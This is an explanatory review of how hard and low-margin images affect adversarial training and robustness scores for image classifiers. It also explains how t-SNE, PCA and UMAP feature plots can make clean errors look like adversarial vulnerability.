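Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* that this average gives too little weight to low-margin images. In the ten-image example, suppose an attack moves the borderline image by 1 unit, from 0.3 to −0.7, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The class mean moves by only 0.1, and the loss is 0.01. If an attack instead moves each of the eight typical images by 0.5 in the same direction, all eight are still classified correctly, but the mean moves by 0.4 and the loss is 0.16, which is 16 times as large as for the attack that caused an error.

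Li and colleagues sorted each round's training images from the smallest estimated margin under attack to the largest, and replaced the class-mean loss with one that works on individual images. The new loss pulls each image's features towards those of its own attacked version and of other images in its class, and pushes them away from those of images in other classes.

With ten artificial images per class on CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack was 24.8% with neither change, 26.7% with the sorting alone, 26.0% with the new loss alone and 28.4% with both. These gains come from small networks and mild attacks of 2/255. They are consistent with the argument about averages, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how much influence low-margin images had under each loss. And unlike GAIRAT's weights, sorting changes only the order in which the network sees the images.

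Their definition of robustness doesn't fully support their theoretical case for the hardest images. They show that improving the worst value of a particular loss means improving the smallest margin. But robust accuracy depends on how many images have a positive margin under attack. Raising the worst image's margin from −5 to −1 leaves robust accuracy unchanged, while raising another image's margin from −0.1 to 0.1 improves it.

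### Overfitting to the hardest images

The case against giving hard examples extra weight starts with robust overfitting. Late in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving while accuracy on attacked test images gets worse. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, traced much of this to hard images. They ranked training images by average loss under attack over all of training. The hardest included unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images.

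In one experiment, ResNet-18 networks were each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training caused robust overfitting on a random 10,000 but not on the easiest 10,000. On the hardest 10,000, the network learned almost nothing that carried over to attacked test images, and training for longer or with a different optimiser didn't help. Ordinary training on those hardest images still gave a usable classifier.

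When the network trained on the full dataset, it fitted the easy images first. The loss on the hardest images fell fastest late in training, just as error on attacked test images began to rise. The feature vectors of the hardest images also grew much longer at this stage, until they were nearly as long as those of easy images. Hard examples can therefore move away from the origin of feature space without any gain in test robustness. Vector length alone doesn't show whether they also moved closer to their own class's centre.

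Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model in which hard images come from groups whose two class means are close together. For each group of test images, the error under attack is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a − ε, where a is larger if the network trained on easier images. Suppose a is 2 after training on easy images and 1.5 after training on hard ones. Without an attack, the errors are 2.3% and 6.7%, a gap of about 4 points. An attack with ε = 1 raises them to 15.9% and 30.9%, so the same difference in training data now produces a gap of 15 points.

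Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite of GAIRAT's weighting. They weighted each image by the probability the network assigned to its correct label under attack, so hard images counted for less. In a fast form of adversarial training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%. Accuracy reached 51.17% when they kept equal weights and instead blended each label with a running average of the network's predictions.

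However, networks did better with the hard images included if training stopped before overfitting began. Another successful method gives hard images smaller perturbations during training. MMA training has a similar effect because it stops the perturbation for a borderline example at the decision boundary. Both methods keep the hard images but require less robustness around them.

### Do networks memorise the hardest labels?

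Lee and colleagues propose that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising their labels. Their model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and three kinds of feature. Each entry in the table is a feature's average value, and every feature not fixed at zero also has random noise with variance 1.

| Feature | Normal image | Hard image in training | Unseen hard image |
|---|---|---|---|
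| One robust feature | ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Many weak features | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| One memorisation feature | 0 | ηy | βηy |

The analysis assumes βη < ε < η, so an attack of size ε can reverse the sign of the average of a weak feature but not of a robust one. After adversarial training on m normal and n hard images, the network ignores the weak features and weights the robust and memorisation features in the ratio m to n. The memorisation feature works for the hard training images but is no better than a weak feature for new ones.

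According to one theorem, adding hard images to the training set lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test images. On hard test images, clean accuracy rises but robust accuracy falls.

The result for normal images depends on the classifier's offset, b. With η = 2, ε = 1 and b = 0.5, robust accuracy on normal images is 81.2% without hard training images and 78.6% with equal numbers of normal and hard ones. With b = 0, it is 84.1% in both cases, because shrinking the weight on the only useful feature doesn't change the sign of the score. The two classes are equally common and mirror each other, so it isn't obvious why training would produce a non-zero offset. The model also assumes that hard images have no robust feature, which is a large part of what it is meant to explain.

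The experiments are more persuasive. Lee and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training, then removed 10,000 at a time. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

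The hardest images therefore helped clean accuracy and hurt robust accuracy. The benefit of removing them depended on the attack size. When the limit was 2/255 instead of 8/255, removing the hardest tenth lowered robust accuracy from 83.04% to 82.70%. This fits the idea that hard images hurt robust training when the region around them crosses the decision boundary.

Two further tests support the memorisation explanation. A network trained on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on them, while one trained without them scored 0%. Some of that gap arises because the images were chosen from those that networks often get wrong, and a network that correctly recognises a mislabelled image is also marked wrong. In the second test, the researchers gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, and robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, so the original labels had apparently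 contributed little to it.

Removing images means choosing a cut-off, so Lee and colleagues developed difficulty-proportional label smoothing. Ordinary label smoothing lowers the target probability for the labelled class below 100% and shares the rest among the other classes. Their version lowers it more for harder images:

target for the labelled class = 1 − (1 − λ)s

Here s runs from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the hardest image's target for its label. With ten classes and λ = 0.7, for example, an image halfway up the scale has a target of 85% for its label and about 1.7% for each other class.

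On CIFAR-10, smoothing labels more for hard images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 87.13%. Smoothing every label by the same average amount gave only 51.99%, which suggests that the extra smoothing on hard images mattered. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy rose by almost 24 points under PGD but by only 7 under Adaptive Auto Attack, so much of the apparent gain was resistance to one kind of attack.

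### Which images count as hard?

Liu and colleagues report that an image's difficulty depends mainly on the image and the attack used in training, and hardly at all on the network's architecture. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary training worked almost as well with 10,000 hard images as with 10,000 easy ones, giving test accuracies of 77.6% and 78.5%. Adversarial training on the hard images gave 8.7% robust accuracy, which is below chance, compared with 39.6% for training on the easy ones.

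The difficulty rankings from ordinary and robust training still overlap. Lee and colleagues' smoothing method raised robust accuracy to 52.9% even when it used difficulty scores from ordinarily trained networks. These experiments provide less evidence about whether hard images are concentrated in particular classes. Liu and colleagues, for example, took 1,000 images from every class, which hides any such imbalance.

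The two sides also define "hard" differently. GAIRAT counts the attack steps that the current network withstands, Liu and colleagues average the loss under attack over all of training, and Lee and colleagues count repeated errors. In their proofs, Lee and colleagues use "hard" in two further senses, for an image close to the boundary and for one with no robust feature.

GAIRAT's count of attack steps is zero whenever the network's prediction differs from the label before any attack, whether the image lies just across the decision boundary or is confidently misclassified near a wrong class's centre. All these images get the maximum weight, including mislabelled ones that the network recognises correctly. Correctly classified images near the boundary also get a high weight, but they could be far more useful to learn from. Extra weight could therefore help with borderline images but do harm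 with images that the network keeps getting wrong.

None of these studies separated the two groups and varied their weights independently. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who removed the hardest images from CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose as they removed up to about the hardest fifth, then began to fall as they removed more, so the slightly easier images were still worth keeping.

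## How do hard examples change a robustness score?

Hard examples can lower a robustness score in two ways. Some are clean errors, which the model gets wrong even without an attack, and robustness tests usually count these as failures. The model classifies others correctly, but by such a small margin that even a weak attack might change its answer.

### Counting the failures

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and it has two parts:

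robust error = clean error rate + share of images that are right at first and wrong under attack

The ten-image example has eight typical images, one borderline example and one confident clean error, all labelled A. Suppose an attack moves the typical images 1 unit towards B and the borderline image 4 units. The same pixel limit can move images by different amounts because a network is more sensitive around some images than others. The typical images go from 3.8 to 2.8 and stay correct, while the borderline image goes from 0.3 to −3.7 and becomes an error.

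Clean accuracy is then 90% and robust accuracy is 80%. The attack succeeded on one of the nine images that the model initially classified correctly, so the attack success rate is 11%. Two images count as failures in robust accuracy, but the attack caused only one of those failures.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gives clean and robust accuracies for two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

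| Training and attack limit | Clean error rate | Robust error | Share of failures that preceded the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3/255 | 5.9% | 96.3% | 6% | 96% |
| Ordinary, 8/255 | 5.9% | 99.3% | 6% | 99% |
| Adversarial, 3/255 | 12.2% | 16.8% | 73% | 5% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 12.2% | 38.4% | 32% | 30% |
| Adversarial, 16/255 | 12.2% | 85.8% | 14% | 84% |

Clean errors hardly affect the ordinary network's score, because the attack makes it misclassify nearly all the other images. For the adversarially trained network at 3/255, almost three quarters of the failures were images it already misclassified before the attack. The attack in these tests targeted one chosen wrong class per image. An attack that could pick the easiest wrong class would probably cause more failures, so clean errors would make up a smaller share.

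That share doesn't always grow as models become more robust. It grows only if robust error falls faster than clean error. In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, a well-known adversarially trained network had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, so clean errors made up 23% of its failures. The strongest network that Wang started from in 2026 had 93.7% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy, which gives 24%. Both kinds of error had roughly halved, so the share barely moved. (Wang's tests were less thorough than Croce and Hein's, so the comparison is a rough one.)

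When Wang added a distance-based classifier to that network, the share rose to 34%. Errors caused by the attack fell by 4.1 points, from 19.6% of all images to 15.5%, but clean errors rose by 1.8 points, so robust accuracy improved by only 2.3 points. Some of the added clean errors may be borderline images that the attack used to flip and that the new classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

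### Different ways to score a clean error

Researchers differ in how they treat clean errors. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that many papers accept an adversarial example only if the model classified the original image correctly, but others don't require this. Some count any change in the model's prediction as a success, even a change from a wrong answer to the right one.

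The choice also affects scores based on distance. One common score is the average size of the smallest change that produces an error. If "error" means any answer that differs from the label, an input the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero.

Suppose the smallest pixel change that alters the prediction has length 1 for the eight typical images and the confident clean error, and length 0.2 for the borderline image. These ten images then have three possible averages.

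| Treatment of the clean error | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Counts as 0, since the answer is already wrong | 0.82 |
| Left out | 0.91 |
| Counts as 1, the change needed to alter the wrong answer | 0.92 |

The median is 1 in all three cases, so it is less sensitive to a few clean errors, but also to a few borderline images, which may be the ones that matter.

Robust accuracy is the right score for estimating how often a system will answer correctly under attack. It counts images the model already misclassifies as errors, since an attacker who wants any mistake can leave those images unchanged. The attack success rate is better for comparing attacks on a single model, because every attack starts from the same correctly classified images.

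Comparing models by attack success rate can be misleading. Suppose a second model gets the borderline image wrong even without an attack and is otherwise identical to the first. Its clean and robust accuracy are both 80%, and its attack success rate is 0%. That rate makes the model look perfectly robust, but only because it excludes images the model already gets wrong. Researchers can avoid this by testing both models only on images that both get right, although this removes many of the hard examples and so makes the test easier.

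Some applications need a narrower score. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that the model labels as harmless. The robustness score would then exclude clean errors in which the model labels a harmless program as malicious, though these may annoy users. None of these scores corrects for wrong test labels, which can make a correct answer count as a clean error.

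Publishing clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy solves most of these problems, because readers can calculate the attack success rate from the two. An average distance is harder to interpret unless the researchers say how they treated clean errors.

### Do correct but hard images fall first?

For an ordinary network at the usual attack sizes, the order in which images fail hardly affects the robustness score. Crawford and colleagues tested one that kept less than 1% accuracy at 8/255, so it misclassified almost every image. Any difference between easy and hard images can only appear under weaker attacks or in more robust models.

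Ngnawé and colleagues' comparison of the two margins suggests that, in robustly trained models, images with small feature margins tend to be the first misclassified as attacks get stronger. However, their rankings include images the model misclassifies without an attack as well as those it classifies correctly.

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) asked whether it is possible to predict which images are easy to attack. For each image, they measured the smallest perturbation that changed a network's prediction. With the fast gradient sign method, they called an image "attackable" if this perturbation was below 0.05 and "robust" if it was above 0.39. With PGD, a stronger attack, they lowered these thresholds to 0.03 (about 8/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) and 0.10.

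Images that needed only small perturbations under one attack usually needed only small ones under the others. The rank correlation between perturbation sizes under the fast gradient sign method and PGD was at least 0.84 in each of three CIFAR-10 networks and at least 0.90 in three CIFAR-100 networks. Quite different methods, such as JSMA and Carlini–Wagner, also gave correlations above 0.8. An image's vulnerability therefore doesn't depend only on which attack is used.

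Raina and Gales trained small detectors to predict vulnerability from the features of three networks, then tested them on a fourth, a Wide ResNet. They compared the detectors with a simpler rule that treats images as attackable when the Wide ResNet's confidence is low and robust when it is high. They scored both methods with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are correct) and recall (the share of target images that the method finds). Each image in this table is either attackable on all four networks or robust on all four.

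| Images to find | Dataset | F1 using confidence | F1 using the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.682 |
| Attackable | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.831 |
| Robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.251 |
| Robust | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.565 |

If half of all images are attackable, a method that flags every image has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The high scores for attackable images are therefore less impressive than they seem, and the scores for robust images are more informative. High confidence was almost useless for finding images that were hard to attack on every network, while the features held some information about which images these were.

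Confidence did better than the detector when the task was to find images that were hard to attack on the Wide ResNet alone, with an F1 of 0.50 compared with 0.44 on CIFAR-10. So a network's confidence gives some information about its own weaknesses, but it is a poor predictor of which images are robust in general.

These results don't isolate hard images that the network classified correctly. Raina and Gales define vulnerability by a change in the network's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right. The Wide ResNet misclassified 18.4% of the unperturbed CIFAR-100 test images, and any of these would count as robust if the wrong prediction was very stable. Low confidence is also only one kind of difficulty, since a network could classify an image confidently and correctly even if it learned that image late in training.

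### Does distance from the centre predict failure?

Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, give a theoretical reason to expect images far from a class centre to be vulnerable. They place one centre per class, using the classifier's weights, so that the network always predicts the class with the nearest centre. They then prove that any change to an image that switches the prediction must have at least this length:

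(D − d_before − d_after) / L

D is the distance between the centres of the classes predicted before and after the attack. d_before is the distance from the image's features to the old class's centre before the attack, and d_after is the distance from its features to the new class's centre after the attack. L is the Lipschitz constant of the layers up to the feature vector.

In the ten-image example, D is 8. For an attack that moves a typical image straight to the boundary, d_before is 0.36 and d_after is 4.01, so the change must be at least 3.6/L. For the borderline image, d_before is 3.70 and the minimum is 0.3/L. The confident clean error has the same minimum as a typical image, 3.6/L, because d_before is the distance to the centre of the predicted class, B. Being near a centre therefore makes a prediction harder to change, whether or not it is correct.

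For ordinary networks, the known limits on L are so high that even a typical image gets almost no guaranteed protection.

Hess and colleagues also tested the idea with an attack that changes one pixel. They took VGG16 and ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further to pull each training image's features towards the mean of its labelled class. On 500 test images, the attack's success rate fell from 44–52% to 13–18% for VGG16 and from 33–34% to 5–7% for ResNet18. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

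The modified networks also used a different measure of confidence, exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the image's features to a class centre. Hess and colleagues treated an image as an outlier if this confidence was below 0.1, that is, if d was above about 1.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rejecting attacked images instead of classifying them correctly. The same rule would reject the borderline image in the ten-image example, which is 3.7 from its own class's centre.

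The meaning of the remaining 5% to 7% also depends on whether images the networks already misclassified counted as successful attacks. The modified ResNet18 networks had clean error rates of 5.2% to 5.8%, so if those images counted, clean errors could make up nearly all of the remainder. Otherwise, the attack was still flipping some correctly classified images.

The experiment compares whole networks before and after extra training, so it can't show that, within a network, the images farther from their own class's centre were misclassified first. One-pixel attacks are also a narrow test, and the MMC network, which similarly pulled features towards class centres, lost all its apparent robustness under stronger attacks.

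### Why a confident clean error can be easy or hard to flip

A confident clean error lies well inside a wrong class's region of feature space, but its input margin also depends on how far a pixel change moves its features. In the ten-image example, the confident clean error is 3.7 from the boundary in feature space. If a pixel change of length 1 moves its features by 2 towards the boundary, the input margin is about 1.85. If the same change moves them by 100, the margin is 0.037. Two clean errors at the same point in feature space could therefore need pixel changes of very different sizes to reach the boundary.

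Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, used small input margins to find a model's confident mistakes on unlabelled images. They measured how much an attack that needs only the model's predictions had to change each image to flip the model's prediction, then subtracted the amount that was normal for images with similar confidence. They first checked the labels of the images with the lowest results, which were unusually easy to flip for their confidence.

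They tested the search on three two-class tasks, each with a built-in weakness. In one, they removed black cats from the training images of a cat-and-dog classifier. In another, they trained a classifier on colour photographs of faces and tested it on greyscale ones. In the third, they trained a shoe classifier for so long that it overfitted. The search covered only images that the model had assigned to one chosen class with more than 65% confidence.

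A model that is 90% confident should be wrong one time in ten, so some errors among confident predictions are expected. Bennette and colleagues therefore divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the model's confidence. For instance, if 50 images have an average confidence of 90%, five errors are expected, and finding ten gives a ratio of 2.

On cats and dogs, the search found about four times as many errors as expected in its first 20 images and more than twice as many in its first 50. The other methods, including random choice, found about as many as expected. The results are averages over 1,000 runs, each on a random selection of 2,000 images. The ratio fell as the search continued, so errors were most common among the images that were easiest to flip.

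Bennette and colleagues suggest that these images contain evidence for both classes. The first mistakes the search found on this task were mostly images of dogs with pale fur or pale backgrounds, which the classifier labelled as cats. One such image also showed a dark nose, a sign of a dog, and a small change made the classifier switch to the right answer. This explanation relies on heatmaps and a handful of images, but it fits the weakness the researchers had built in.

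Other confident clean errors should be much harder to flip. A clear photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat" may be as stable as any other dog photograph, because the network has classified it correctly as a dog. The search targets predictions that are unusually easy to change, so it would tend to miss such images. Its success therefore shows that some confident errors can be found by their small input margins, but doesn't establish that most of them have small margins.

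### Attacks favour easily confused classes

An untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class, but it often results in one that the network already confuses with the right one. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of PGD. The network then classified more than 40% of dog images as cats and more than 40% of cat images as dogs. An even spread of errors over the nine wrong classes would have put at most about 11% in each.

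The cross-entropy gradient explains this preference, because it pushes an image's features towards each wrong class in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. If the network gives a cat image a 4% probability of being a dog and 0.1% for each of the other eight wrong classes, the dog class has 83% of the total weight across the wrong classes, so the attack pushes mainly towards dogs. Hou and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at similar classes.

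Errors on clean images and errors under attack often involve the same pairs of classes, so tables of the two can look similar, with larger counts under attack. But the errors may be on different images. A model under attack could misclassify both a typical cat and a borderline cat as dogs, and the counts for each class wouldn't show which image was misclassified first.

Hou and colleagues used this finding to change adversarial training, giving more weight to pairs of classes that the network confuses. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 58.33% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.70% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 48.09% and 46.90%. The gain fell from almost 12 points to just over one, so most of the improvement under PGD was probably resistance to that particular attack.

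### Are adversarial examples just ordinary errors nearby?

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, propose that if a model makes some errors on clean images in a high-dimensional space, the images it classifies correctly must be close to inputs it gets wrong. Adversarial examples would then follow from ordinary test error, and reducing that error would be the way to remove them.

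They tested this on an artificial task with two spheres around the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, and the model has to say which. For the inner sphere in n dimensions, they prove an upper limit on the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. It is approximately

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Two random points on this sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. If the error rate falls to one in a million, the limit only rises to about 0.21.

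Even if errors cover only 1% of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, most points are close to an error, because nearly all of the surface lies near the equator. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, where most of the points are. Any other arrangement of errors of the same size puts them closer on average.

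Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three designs and found that their average distances to an error were close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure. Another network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18. A simpler network with unlimited training data learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples. On this task, the geometry places even rare errors close to typical points, but it doesn't make errors inevitable.

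The link between error rate and average distance to the nearest error is much weaker on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images, yet the average distance to the nearest error was 6.59. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3. In principle, it could have made the same number of mistakes, but an attacker would have needed to make changes about five times as large.

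Results from Crawford and colleagues are also evidence against a simple link between ordinary errors and adversarial vulnerability. Adversarial training raised the clean error rate from 5.9% to 12.2% but cut robust error at 8/255 from 99.3% to 38.4%. If adversarial examples depended only on how many ordinary mistakes a network made, the adversarially trained network should have been easier to attack.

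Crawford and colleagues argue that there are at least two kinds of adversarial example. In the first, the attack alters patterns that help to predict the class, although people may not notice them. In the second, which they call adversarial bugs, the attack exploits a blind spot in one particular network. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and scored each example by how much the attack changed the copies' average output. A score near 0 means the copies' output barely changed, so the example is probably a bug. A score near 1 means it changed about as much as it would between clean images from the two classes.

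The more common kind depended on the size of the attack. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255 scored below 0.1, compared with 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful attacks still scored below 0.1 at 8/255. Small attacks therefore seem to rely more on blind spots, and larger ones on patterns that other networks have also learned.

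The two kinds also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which makes a network less sensitive to changes in its weights, reduced the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the predictive patterns stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for adversarial training. This is good evidence that the two kinds have partly separate causes, although Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between them.

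Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, compare errors on clean images with errors on attacked ones more directly. To study how pairs of pixels work together, they hide some of the image and measure the network's support for the correct class with both pixels visible, each one alone, and neither. If the support is 0 with neither, 1 with either pixel alone and 3 with both, the pair adds 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1 beyond what the pixels contribute separately. They call this quantity an interaction, and its order is the number of other pixels that are visible.

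Unaltered images that ResNet-18 misclassified had much the same interactions as images it classified correctly. Images it misclassified after an attack had stronger high-order interactions, which depend on most of the image being visible. Images with heavy artificial fog also differed from the unaltered errors, with weaker low-order and middle-order interactions. This suggests that attacks affect images differently from ordinary difficulty.

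The result for clean errors didn't carry over to Swin-T, a network with a different design. There, low-order interactions tended to support the correct class in correctly classified images and to count against it in clean errors. Each set had only 50 images, and the attack limit of 16/255 was twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. The clean errors also weren't matched for difficulty with the images that the attack flipped.

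Both views can be partly right because they concern different quantities. Gilmer and colleagues measure how far a typical input is from the nearest mistake, while the other two studies look at what an attack changes once it has succeeded. Test error may limit how robust a classifier can be, but the MNIST result suggests that real networks are often much less robust than that limit allows. If so, an attack can still make a network misclassify many images that aren't hard.

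## How can hard examples in a feature plot be mistaken for adversarial vulnerability?

After the attack in the ten-image example, two images labelled A lie beside the centre of class B. The attack moved the borderline image to (−3.7, 0.1), but the confident clean error was at (−3.7, 0.2) before the attack. The two are 0.1 apart, so someone who sees only the features after the attack could easily conclude that the attack pushed both into the wrong class.

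A second plot, of the features before the attack, helps a little. It has one A image beside B's centre instead of two, so the attack must have moved at least one there. But unless the plots identify individual images, they don't show which of the two moved. In a real plot with thousands of overlapping dots, even counting the A images near B's centre is hard.

Both A images stand out among the Bs when the dots are coloured by true label, but look like ordinary Bs when the dots are coloured by predicted class.

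Most networks have hundreds of features, so researchers have to reduce them to two dimensions before plotting, and the reduction can put dots in misleading places.

### What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. A PCA plot places each image by its position along these two directions. Two images can appear closer together in the plot than they are in feature space, but not farther apart. Dots that touch may therefore represent images that differ greatly in a direction the plot leaves out.

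A two-dimensional PCA plot can lose a lot of information. After full neural collapse, the centres of ten classes are all equally far apart, so they span nine dimensions with equal variation in each. The plot keeps only two of those dimensions, or 22% of the variation. A cat image that appears to lie on top of the dog cluster may therefore be far from it in the full feature space.

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It tries to keep neighbours together, even if longer distances change. It first converts the distances between feature vectors into similarities:

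p(j|i) = exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖z_i − z_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

Here z_i and z_j are the feature vectors of images i and j. The method chooses a width σ_i for each image so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then makes the similarity symmetric, with p_ij = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n for n images. If m_i is the position of image i on the two-dimensional map, the similarity between two dots is

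q_ij = (1 + ‖m_i − m_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖m_k − m_l‖²)⁻¹

Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

These formulas explain why the gaps between clusters are unreliable. With σ = 1, images 10 units apart and images 20 units apart both have similarities so close to zero that t-SNE treats them almost identically. Similarity also falls more slowly with distance in the plot than in feature space, reaching 1% of its maximum at a distance of about 10 rather than about 3. Clusters that nearly touch in feature space can therefore have a wide gap between them in the plot.

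Cluster sizes in the plot are unreliable because σ_i adapts to each image's surroundings. If every distance inside an isolated cluster became ten times longer, σ_i would also grow tenfold and the similarities would stay the same, so a compact class and a widely scattered one can look equally tight.

Isolated images cause a similar problem. When an image is far from all the others, t-SNE widens σ_i until the image has enough neighbours, so its dot may end up at the edge of a cluster. A dot can also sit alone because it got stuck while t-SNE was rearranging the map, even if its image has close neighbours in feature space.

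UMAP links each image to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then positions the dots by making linked ones attract each other and unlinked ones repel. The strength of a link is exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance to that neighbour, ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and σ is a scale set separately for each image. The link to the nearest neighbour always has a strength of 1, whether that neighbour is 0.1 units away or 100. An unusual photograph that is far from every cluster can therefore look like an ordinary member of the nearest one.

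In t-SNE and UMAP, a dot's position also depends on which other images are in the plot. If researchers make separate t-SNE maps for clean and attacked images, an image's dot can appear in a different place on each map even if its features haven't changed.

None of the three methods uses the classifier's weights, so the plots don't show the decision boundary. A dot surrounded by Bs in a t-SNE or UMAP plot probably has B neighbours in feature space, but the network may still classify it as an A.

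### Should clean and attacked points blend?

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, propose that if a classifier can withstand an attack, its clean and attacked images should blend together in a t-SNE plot.

The plots showed one randomly chosen class of MNIST digits, with its clean images in green, their attacked versions in red and the other classes in blue. The red dots formed several small groups away from the green ones for an ordinary network, but blended with them for two adversarially trained networks. For a network trained with a method called ATDA, the red and green dots blended when the attack was the fast gradient sign method, but not when it was BIM, a repeated-step attack similar to PGD.

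The measured accuracies fit the ATDA plots. On MNIST, ATDA's accuracy was 96% under the fast gradient sign method and 74% under the basic iterative method (BIM). With a lower learning rate, it was 98% and 20%, respectively. Liu and colleagues don't say whether their sample included examples that the model misclassified without any attack.

The rule is sound for a single image and its attacked version, because the prediction can't change if the features don't. But the rule compares groups of dots, and groups can be misleading in both directions. In the ten-image example, the attack moves the eight typical images from 3.8 to 2.8. Their clean and attacked dots don't overlap, yet the network still classifies all eight correctly. Now suppose a group of borderline images has margins spread between 0.05 and 0.3, and an attack moves each image 0.1 towards the boundary. The clean and attacked dots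 overlap heavily, but every image with a margin below 0.1 is misclassified.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2020) includes plots that don't follow the rule. The paper compares an adversarially trained MNIST network with one whose training also pulled together the features of clean and attacked images, and of images in the same class. The extra training raised accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 88.1% to 94.5%.

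They plotted successful and failed attacks separately, which helps because only successful attacks show what an error looks like. The failed attacks were mixed in with the clean images in the less robust network, while both kinds of attack lay apart from the clean images in the more robust one.

Clean errors are too rare to explain this. At the attack strength used for those accuracies, they could make up at most about 6% of the first network's errors and 12% of the second's. t-SNE more likely turned small but consistent shifts into visible gaps. Bui and colleagues trained the second network to keep clean and attacked features close, so a large separation would be surprising. The features also came from a layer several steps before the classifier's output, so later layers could have brought the clean and attacked features together.

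### How many of the misplaced dots were there before?

Clean errors can explain more of the disorder in a feature plot when a network makes more of them. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) plots all 10,000 MNIST test images for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. Under attack, the ordinary network's classes lose their clear grouping, while the robust network's classes remain distinct. Both networks have about 99% clean accuracy, so only about 100 dots in each plot are clean errors. These are far too few to explain the disorder in the ordinary network's plot, but they could explain some of the stray dots in the robust network's.

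On CIFAR-10, clean errors are common enough to affect how the whole feature plot looks. In *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used t-SNE to plot 500 images from each of five classes, with clean images in one row and attacked images in another. They were testing a method that trains a robust network to keep its features close to those of an ordinary, more accurate network.

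The ordinary network had five clear clusters for clean images and ten for attacked ones. The extra clusters probably appeared because the attack could push images into any of the ten classes, including the five that weren't in the plot. In existing robust networks, the attacked images formed five clusters to some degree, but the clean clusters had blurred edges. Cao and colleagues linked this blurring to lower accuracy on clean images. Their own method gave clear clusters for both clean and attacked images.

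The paper, which used TRADES as its starting point, doesn't mention removing or marking clean errors (images misclassified without any attack), but its accuracy figures show roughly how many to expect among 2,500 images. The table assumes that the five classes are typical and that clean errors remain errors under attack.

| | Ordinary network | TRADES | TRADES with their method |
|---|---|---|---|
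| Wrong before the attack | 140 | 470 | 310 |
| Wrong under PGD | 2,500 | 1,160 | 1,130 |
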